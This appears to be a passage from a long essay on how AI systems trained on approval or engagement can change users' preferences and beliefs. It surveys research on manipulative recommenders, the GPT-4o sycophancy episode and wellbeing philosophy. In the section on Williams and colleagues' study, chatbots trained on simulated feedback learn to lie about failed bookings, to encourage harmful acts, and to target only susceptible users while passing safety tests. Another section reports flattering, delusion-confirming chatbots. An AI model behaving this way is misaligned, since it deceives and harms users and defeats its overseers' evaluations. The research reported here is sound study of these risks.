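Designers may also misjudge how far ahead their system looks. Suppose a recommender picks whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses one video at a time, but its prediction covers the rest of the session, including later recommendations. The company then retrains the predictor on the resulting sessions and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop is a standard way of solving the long-horizon problem. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop ends at the same policy as a system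 built to plan over the whole session. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get and real audiences keep changing, so actual recommenders may fall well short of that policy.

### The heroin model

In the examples so far, the system's objective scored later outcomes by the changed person's preferences. A designer could instead have the system treat a person's preferences as a fixed fact that it can learn but not alter. Armstrong argues in *Heroin model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that such a system can still end up creating the preferences it satisfies.

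The machine in his model can either force heroin on a person or not. The person will desperately seek more if it does, and will make moderate efforts to avoid the drug if it doesn't. The machine assumes that people act rationally on their preferences and considers 25 possible reward functions. Five are simple, ranging from a strong liking for heroin to a strong dislike. The other 20 are conditional, such as "likes heroin a lot if someone has forced it on them, and mildly dislikes it otherwise".

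At first the machine knows little about how people react. It gives a 45% probability to a strong dislike and 45% to a mild one. Even if the remaining 10% all went to a strong liking, forcing the drug would have an expected value of

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

while leaving the person alone would come to 1.15. The machine leaves the person alone.

Then the machine learns exactly how people behave, including what they do after someone has forced heroin on them. Of the 25 reward functions, only the conditional one quoted above fits a rational person who acts this way. That function assigns 2 to forcing heroin on the person and 1 to leaving them alone, so the machine forces heroin on them.

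The machine wrongly treated the person's actions as always expressing a lasting preference, when the drug had overwritten what they wanted. It predicted behaviour correctly, and became dangerous only when its predictions improved. More observation can't correct the mistake, because some conditional reward function will fit whatever people do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem later generalised this point. An assistant in the flat could reason in the same way, and conclude that Ben has always been someone who likes Loud after hearing it for ten evenings.

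A commenter on *Heroin model* pointed out that the person never chooses whether the machine forces heroin on them, so their behaviour can't show how they value being forced compared with being left alone. Subtracting 1,000 from every value that applies after the forcing would not change the predicted behaviour, but it would make the machine leave the person alone. Someone replied that the model used the intensity of the search for heroin as a sign of how rewarding the drug was. The commenter answered that a desperate search could just as well show how bad it is to go without.

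This objection refutes the specific claim that the machine will force the drug. But the machine's decision would still depend on an arbitrary choice of scale and on nothing the person did, which is worrying. As a fix, the commenter suggests looking at whether people try to bring the event about or prevent it. If Ben reaches for the volume dial on the second loud evening, that is evidence about the change itself, and the assistant should count it. But Ben can only resist the change if he notices it, and he might not if the volume rose slowly enough.

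### Removing the motive without removing the influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the system's incentive to influence people. They call part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. People's preferences and political beliefs are typical examples. Writing a reward function for the right preferences would be hard, so they aim to design the system so that it gains nothing by changing them.

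Researchers in this area draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A system can have a motive to control a person's preferences only if a path of arrows leads from its action to the preferences and on to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests for such a motive by checking whether the choice would matter if the system could choose its effect on one variable separately from all its other effects.

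A path-specific objective leaves the system's influence on a person's preferences out of the calculation, though that influence still exists in the world. The designer picks a default action and estimates how the person's preferences would develop under it. The system then scores every possible action as if preferences would develop that way whatever it did. To estimate this, the designer can simulate a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how preferences usually drift, or freeze them as they are now. With Ben's values frozen, an evening of Loud scores 10 however many have come before it. Low scores 13, so the plan to change him no longer gives the higher score.

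Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person in and gets 10. A robot with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay where they are, so the short route has no value in its calculations and it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short route. Its objective gives it no reason to push anyone, but also no special reason to avoid doing so by accident.

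That gap matters in their second test, which simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. By assumption, users become more interested in the topics the system shows them. At regular intervals, the training procedure replaces the systems that have collected the fewest clicks with copies of those that have collected the most, which favours systems that make users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which is enough to change their preferences in this simulation.

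The same thing could happen in the flat. Suppose each evening of Low raises Ben's value for Loud by 0.1. The assistant plays Low because it is the best option given the flatmates' current values. After 31 evenings, Ben values Loud at 3.1, which brings Loud's total to 13.1, more than Low's. The assistant, which each evening treats Ben's current values as fixed, switches to Loud, and ten evenings later he likes it best. Ben ends up where the first assistant would have taken him, about a month later, even though this assistant never counted changing his values as a reason to choose a plan.

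So the method keeps people safe only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to change them for the worse. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions. But someone's views aren't stable if the content that best fits them also happens to radicalise that person. A designer can disprove stability with one example, but proving it is much harder. The designer also has to observe people's preferences, draw the right diagram, and estimate what would have happened under the default. Experiments alone can't provide that estimate beyond a single step, though a simulation can.

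Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive by what the best policies do to people, not by motive. An objective that had nothing to do with people could therefore still create an influence incentive if the best way to pursue it always changed them. A designer needs this broad definition to learn what will happen to users, but needs a narrower one that includes motive to learn whether the system has a reason to manipulate them.

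### What the incentive needs in order to matter

An influence incentive describes the best policies for an objective, and a real system's policy may be far from the best. For the incentive to affect anyone, the system must be able to change people. If Ben's taste in music could not change, loud evenings would only lower the total. The system's horizon must also be long enough for changing people to improve its score on the objective, although with clickbait one step is enough.

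Finally, training has to find the strategy. If an assistant chose options at random, the probability that it would play Loud on ten given evenings in a row would be (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. In a single flat, this would probably never happen. A company that trained one assistant on a million flats would expect it to happen in about 17 of them during the first ten evenings. The training procedure would have to track those 17 households long enough to connect the later high scores with the earlier loud music. If each loud evening shifted Ben's taste a little, the scores would start to rise sooner and the pattern would be much easier to learn. An assistant with an accurate model of how Ben's taste develops could calculate the strategy in advance instead of finding it by chance.

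## What trained and deployed systems have done to users' preferences

Researchers have tested whether incentives to influence users affect how real systems behave by simulating users, running experiments on volunteers and analysing conversations with a chatbot in everyday use.

The results measure different things. Suppose Ben gives the assistant a thumbs-up after a loud evening. His preference may have changed, so that he now likes loud music. Or his beliefs may have changed, so that he dislikes loud music as much as ever but thinks Ana had a terrible day and needed it, because the assistant told him so. Or the assistant may have won his approval for the moment by praising his patience, without changing his preferences or beliefs. A system trained on thumbs-ups gets the same reward in all three cases.

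### Simulated viewers

Preference changes are easiest to demonstrate in a simulation, where researchers can look up what a user wants. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated people choosing items from a feed. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and the user values an item more the closer it lies to that direction. Users pick items by the noisy-choice rule, and over time they shift their tastes towards ones they expect the feed to satisfy. The assumption about shifting tastes comes from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences.

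The researchers made users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others, so a feed could get more engagement by moving users to those parts. They trained one recommender to consider only the next item and another to maximise engagement over a longer sequence. The second moved users far from their original tastes and gathered them in one small region. The first had a weaker effect of the same kind. When the feed chose items at random, users stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

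The study scored each recommender's choices by three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed with the random feed.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

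Of the first two recommenders, the long-horizon one scores higher when judged by the preferences it helped create, but lower when judged by the other two sets. The plan to change Ben had the same pattern. The third recommender also planned ahead, but its objective gave equal weight to all three sets of preferences. It got about 30% less engagement and kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

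Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on recorded choices to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift people's tastes. The model had no direct data on those tastes, but it ranked the ordinary and penalised long-horizon recommenders in the right order. It relies on an assumption about how people choose, so it is still hard to separate what people want from their mistakes.

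This is evidence of changed preferences, but the simulated users' tastes changed according to rules the researchers wrote. The researchers say openly that they chose a setup in which manipulation would be rewarded. The simulation therefore shows that ordinary training can find a manipulative strategy when one exists, but it does not show how often one exists for real feeds and real people.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

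Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved the test to language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle. They used four settings:

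- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In an advice service, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
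- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

Most people seeking help with an addiction presumably don't want a therapist who recommends drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mix of users. Some were susceptible, meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval, and the rest approved of sound advice. Each conversation began with some background on the user, which could give the chatbot clues. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice. It still did this when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

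The chatbot learned to treat susceptible users differently because doing so earned more thumbs-ups. Suppose, for simplicity, that 20 users out of 1,000 are susceptible, and each user gives a thumbs-up only to the kind of answer they favour. Giving everyone sound advice earns 980 thumbs-ups, and giving everyone encouragement earns 20. Giving encouragement to the susceptible users and sound advice to the rest earns all 1,000. A company that looked at this last chatbot's average behaviour would find that it behaved well 98% of the time.

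One of the two main safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when the safety examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on tests of flattery and toxicity, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful answers.

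The other safeguard was to have a second language model read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline cases. In the booking service, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to discourage people from booking, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

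The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, but someone checking it for signs of ill will would usually have found expressions of concern for the user.

None of the four settings reproduces what the assistant did to Ben. The therapy users already wanted the harmful thing, and the chatbot won their approval by endorsing it, as it did with the political users. The booking chatbot misled users about the facts. The advice service comes closest, because the chatbot influenced what users did and then benefited from their better mood. But the researchers had decided in advance that the harmful action would make users happier, which they admit is unrealistic. They also trained on conversations of only one or two steps. When they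 tried up to ten, training became unstable and the chatbot was no more harmful, so gradually changing somebody's tastes remains untested.

Cost and ethical concerns kept the team from testing on real users. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also about beliefs, in which training on human ratings led language models to mislead real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

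### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which had been trained using users' thumbs-ups. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its replies were aimed at pleasing the user. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

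Companies train chatbots on a combination of reward signals that score answers in different ways. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that an update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

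OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but its standard evaluations missed the problem, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The company also asked human testers to look at tone and style, but didn't tell them to watch for sycophancy. Some said the model seemed slightly "off". In A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to the new and old versions, users liked the new one, and OpenAI released it.

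The A/B tests may have accurately measured what users liked, but they relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. They were therefore poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval. The testers' vague unease was better evidence, but it was given less weight than the A/B results.

OpenAI later said it would refine its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, and would add safeguards for honesty. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes OpenAI's admission that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison (2025), who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, welcomed the second for describing in detail how the company makes and tests its updates.

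The episode confirms one part of the theory outside a simulation, since a reward based on users' approval helped make a widely used system worse for them. But it is only evidence about what users approved of in the moment. A rating can't show whether a person who was told that an impulsive plan was brilliant came to believe it, or wanted anything different a month later.

### Flattery and quarrels

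Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured what flattery does to people who ask for advice about a conflict. They first tested 11 language models, which endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

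The Decoder describes one example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was commendable and that it was unfortunate no bins had been provided.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to the study's preprint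 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger for the imagined dilemmas, at 1.5 to 2 points on being right and 1 to 1.5 points on willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

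Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. They trusted the flattering chatbot more, and some described it as objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it without reducing its effect on their judgement.

The likely mechanism is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Suppose Ana and Ben argue about the volume, and each consults a flattering chatbot. Both come away surer that they were right and less inclined to apologise, so the quarrel is further from ending, yet both give their chatbot a higher rating. This two-sided outcome is an inference, because the experiments followed only one party to each conflict. The underlying problem is that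 neither person can rate the replies the other received.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so the gap between the groups combines the effect of flattery with the effect of being told off by a machine. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have owed no apology. The tests of the 11 models date from 2025, so they don't show how much newer models flatter.

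Still, these are randomised experiments on real people, and they show changes in beliefs about who was right and in intentions, which are closer to preferences than beliefs are. The researchers measured both straight after the exchange, so someone who felt blameless then may have apologised the next day.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often something happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. The study looked for "situational disempowerment". A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that they hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or act against those values. Somebody who simply changes their habits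 or forgets how to read a map doesn't count.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One language model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A second graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales:

- Reality distortion is severe when, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot.
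- Value judgement distortion is severe when the user systematically hands moral judgements to the chatbot.
- Action distortion is severe when the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise.

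Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

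In the worst conversations, the chatbot typically built on the user's existing suspicions and seldom invented anything. When users asked whether a partner was manipulating them or a colleague was plotting against them, it emphatically confirmed their suspicions. The potential distortions most often concerned other people's states of mind. The chatbot sometimes labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. As in the flattery experiments, it judged people from the user's account alone.

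The study also searched for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720), users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018% (about 270), they regretted something they had done on the chatbot's advice. Many had sent partners or relatives messages the chatbot had written, and later said things like "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

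In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a much lower share, often because the users had noticed and regretted it. A company could therefore use ratings to detect harms that users recognise, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy will tend to rate the conversation well because they think the chatbot revealed the truth.

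Whether training makes this worse depends on how a company uses such ratings. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated up to 32 answers to each and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much, whereas relying on raw thumbs-ups might have raised it more.

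In the rated sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers can't say how much of it the models caused. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study offers good evidence that some real users' beliefs changed for the worse during conversations, and that a few did things they regretted. It provides little evidence about lasting preferences because it couldn't track users from one conversation to the next.

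### Companions and dependence

The same study found people using Claude as a companion. Among 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment, users most often treated it as a substitute for a therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some had given it a name and an anniversary, and kept files to continue the relationship across conversations. Among 3,850 conversations with signs of dependence, roughly a quarter of users had no support from other people or had rejected it.

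These figures can't establish that chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may seek them out. A companion chatbot may comfort someone who would otherwise have nobody, but it may also make human company seem not worth the effort. That would be a changed preference of the kind Russell's first principle is supposed to guard against. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to randomly assign people to different kinds of chatbot use and measure their loneliness and social life over time. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* links to a randomised trial of chatbots' psychosocial effects run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

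### Change compared with what

To show that a system changed someone's preferences, researchers need an inaction baseline, an estimate of what that person would have preferred without the system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses why one is hard to find. The simplest method is to compare people with their former selves, but people change all the time without being manipulated, and many changes are good, as when a news feed leaves its readers better informed. The random feed in the 2022 simulation was an attempt at a better comparison, though a feed of random items is an odd substitute for having no feed.

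Asking people whether a system influenced them is unreliable, because they may not have noticed and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. The companies that own the systems could run better studies or let others do so, but Carroll and colleagues note that these companies rarely permit research that might embarrass them.

The disempowerment study covered a huge number of real conversations but had no comparison group. Random assignment provides one, and the feed experiments around the 2024 election show that researchers can maintain it for months. The flattery experiments also used random assignment but ended within a single session.

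For the flat, an adequate study would need roughly 1,000 pairs of flatmates, half of them with an assistant trained on their approval. Suppose that after six months, the quieter flatmates with an assistant valued Loud at 3 on average, up from 0, while those without one had risen to 2 because they lived with someone who plays loud music. The assistant would be responsible for 1 point. A before-and-after comparison would put its effect at 3 points, and a count of thumbs-ups would not reveal the change.

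## When satisfied people are not well off

A study of that kind could show that an assistant had changed what Ben wants, but not whether the change was bad for him. If he now enjoys the noise and says he is happy, it is hard to say what harm he has suffered. The question matters because a system scored on satisfaction can raise its score by changing people in this way.

A sedated state is one in which a person is content because they have come to want or feel less, not because their life has improved. Asking such people whether anything is wrong won't help, since they have no complaint. They can reach this state in at least four ways:

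- Stimulation of pleasure: an implant gives Ben a steady feeling of bliss. The music still keeps him awake, but he no longer minds.
- False belief: in an example by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes, a businessman is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. They are all pretending, for their own gain.
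- Lowered wants: the assistant gradually changes Ana, who used to love music, until she no longer cares about it.
- Removed prompts: Ana would want to join a choir if she ever heard a good one. The assistant has learned that new interests lead to frustrated evenings, so it hides concert notices and friends' invitations, and the want never forms.

### What each theory of wellbeing condemns

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Under a given theory, one of these routes is bad if it leaves the person worse off, by that theory's measure, than they would otherwise have been.

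According to hedonism, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, Ben is well off while his implant keeps him blissful, and the businessman is well off unless he finds out. Ana may be worse off even though she is content, because being content is not the same as feeling pleasure. She has lost something if she used to enjoy music more than she suffered from going without it, or if the choir would have brought her more pleasure than frustration.

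Desire theories hold that wellbeing is actually getting what one wants, so feeling satisfied is not enough. The businessman wants love and gets a pretence of it, which makes him badly off however he feels. Ben is badly off too, as long as he still wants to sleep. But if the bliss eventually drives out all his other wants, the simplest desire theory, which counts only current desires, no longer implies that he is badly off. Nor does it imply that Ana's indifference or the missing choir is bad for her, because she has no unmet desire in either case.

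According to objective list theories, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people even if they don't want or enjoy them. Such a theory can imply that all four routes are bad for a person, depending on what is on the list and what the person has lost.

| Route | Hedonism | Simple desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Accepts it | Condemns it while other wants go unmet | Condemns it if listed goods are lost |
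| False belief | Accepts it unless discovered | Condemns it | Condemns it |
| Lowered wants | Condemns it if pleasure falls | Accepts it | Condemns it if listed goods are lost |
| Removed prompts | Condemns it if pleasure is missed | Accepts it | Condemns it if listed goods are missed |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a deeper objection to desire theories and traces it to Aristotle. We want to write a great novel because we think it would be a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy our desire. If that is right, removing a person's desire to write doesn't remove the reason to write, which would explain how Ana can lose something without missing it.

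Critics usually call objective lists elitist because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. A hybrid theory answers this by counting friendship, for example, only when the person also enjoys or wants it. On this view, a man whose friendships have stopped mattering to him is worse off than before, but forcing him to attend parties won't help unless he starts to enjoy them. Someone could also accept a demanding list and still oppose all interference in other people's lives, because a theory of what is good for people doesn't by itself justify imposing it.

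In ordinary life, a designer can often avoid choosing between these theories, because something like good health tends to bring pleasure and also helps people get what they want. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that the theories' goals will diverge as technology makes it possible to pursue each one much further. A life optimised for pleasure might become uniform bliss with fewer and fewer preferences, while one optimised for satisfying preferences would look quite different, and each might even get worse by the other's standard.

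### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel. They would float in a tank and believe the experience was real. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life, and everyone else has the same offer, so nobody has to refuse in order to help others. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) suggests imagining that you are the last person alive, which removes duties to others more completely.

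Nozick thought that plugging in to the experience machine would be a serious mistake. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the original question to 79 students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. If most people turn down a life with more pleasure, one explanation is that something besides pleasure is good for them. But this explanation is less convincing if they had other reasons to refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had ignored the terms of the example, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

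The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation by reversing the question. He told students to imagine that they had spent their whole life so far inside a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% wanted to return to reality when they were told nothing about their life there, 13% when they were told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

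De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. This is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The Monaco result is the most striking because half the students turned down both reality and a fortune. But each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much this matters. Of 140 people in the United States, 42% said that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. Another 101 people were told that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept. Some apparent attachment to reality, or to the status quo, therefore seems to be attachment to particular people.

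Weijers had earlier tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55% of students said Boris should choose the machine, roughly 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's version. Weijers attributes about 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, and the rest to choosing for somebody else and removing other distractions.

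In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) replies that people can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure. He gave 81 people a version of the thought experiment in which Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life, and 73 of them chose real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because the survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that the real life was just as happy, so even someone who thought that reality probably had no value, but wasn't certain, would choose it. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

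Hedonists also reply that people who believe reading and playing games are worthwhile in themselves enjoy them more than people who keep checking how much pleasure they are getting. Our attachment to real activities may therefore be a habit that usually brings us more pleasure, and it might mislead us about an unusual case like the machine.

The machine also combines two of the routes to sedation, stimulation and false belief. Another experiment partly separated them by replacing the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better but doesn't change how they perceive the world. The share of people who would accept rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. A pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes, so removing the deception may not explain the whole increase. People who still refuse the pill may object that the feelings it produces don't fit their situation,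 like delight at a funeral.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk, and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences. Those users, however, know they are in a simulation, and the people they meet there are real. If he is right about the status quo, we should be cautious about judging a sedated state from inside or outside it, because people may prefer whichever state is familiar to them.

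### Wanting less when less is available

People often lower or change their wants to fit what is available, and the resulting wants are called adaptive preferences. The standard discussion is *Sour Grapes* (1983) by the philosopher Jon Elster, named after Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants when those wants may already have shrunk to fit what the society offers.

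Elster distinguished the fox's change of mind from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get. The fox doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes, and doesn't know why he has stopped. His change also differs from learning, because he might well want grapes again if the branch dropped within reach. A woman who prefers the village after living in both a city and a village has learned something, and she will probably still prefer the village if a cheap flat comes up in the city.

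The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only a few percent of the widows did, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in that society. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a village in southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They didn't consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme gave them a basis for comparison. They then became much more dissatisfied, so a system that measured its success by satisfaction would have counted the programme as a failure.

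However, the philosopher Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, including many that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes. For example, a violinist who injures her hand might come to love conducting over several years. Her preference has changed to fit her options, but it would be perverse to tell her that her new career doesn't benefit her. Almost everyone's ambitions have adapted in some way to their talents, income and place of birth.

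Some traditions recommend adaptation as a way of life. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, advised people to want events to happen as they do happen. Buddhist teaching traces suffering to craving and offers practices for reducing it. People in both traditions knowingly work at the practice for years, and it is supposed to help them see the world more accurately. Aesop's fox has to deceive himself that the grapes are sour, whereas a Stoic fox could admit that they were sweet and stop minding that he couldn't have them.

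*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* traces the fault to a related error, in which people change what their reasons mean without noticing. For example, a man applies for a job because it offers independence. When he doesn't get it, he decides that his present job offers more independence, but by "independence" he now means only that nobody bothers him at lunch. His new preference only seems to have the same justification as the old one.

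Even when people understand their situation clearly, adapting to a limit is reasonable only if the limit is hard to change. The violinist's hand won't heal, but someone could repair the village's water supply, and the women would be healthier for it whether or not they had adapted to the broken one. An assistant may also cause the limit. If it could buy Ben headphones but teaches him to accept the noise because that is cheaper, his acceptance is no evidence that it has served him well.

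### Three repairs to desire theories

Defenders of desire theories try to exclude bad cases by being more selective about which desires count. One proposal gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning. The drug is free and always available, and going without it is painful. If each satisfied craving counts for 1 point, the addict gains 365 points a year. But most people don't want to be addicts, and a theory that gives priority to this desire can explain why they shouldn't start.

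If we subtracted points for frustrated desires but gave none for satisfied ones, the addict would gain nothing from the drug. This would also make sedation the ideal, because someone who wanted nothing at all would have a perfect score.

Giving priority to whole-life desires fails in the case of the orphan monk, who has trained in a monastery since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he chooses to stay because he has no conception of either life. His desire to remain a monk is about his whole life, yet he might be much better off outside. He has this desire because he has never encountered anything that would make him want something else, not because anyone set out to sedate him.

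A second proposal is to count only fully informed desires, which would have helped the man who rented the noisy flat by the station. It also works for the monk, and for the village women once they understand what clean water would do for them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a desire theory can count only desires that people actually have. If the monk would want to garden once he understood gardening, but doesn't want to now, moving him to a garden wouldn't yet benefit him. Somebody first has to tell him about gardening and see whether he then wants to do it.

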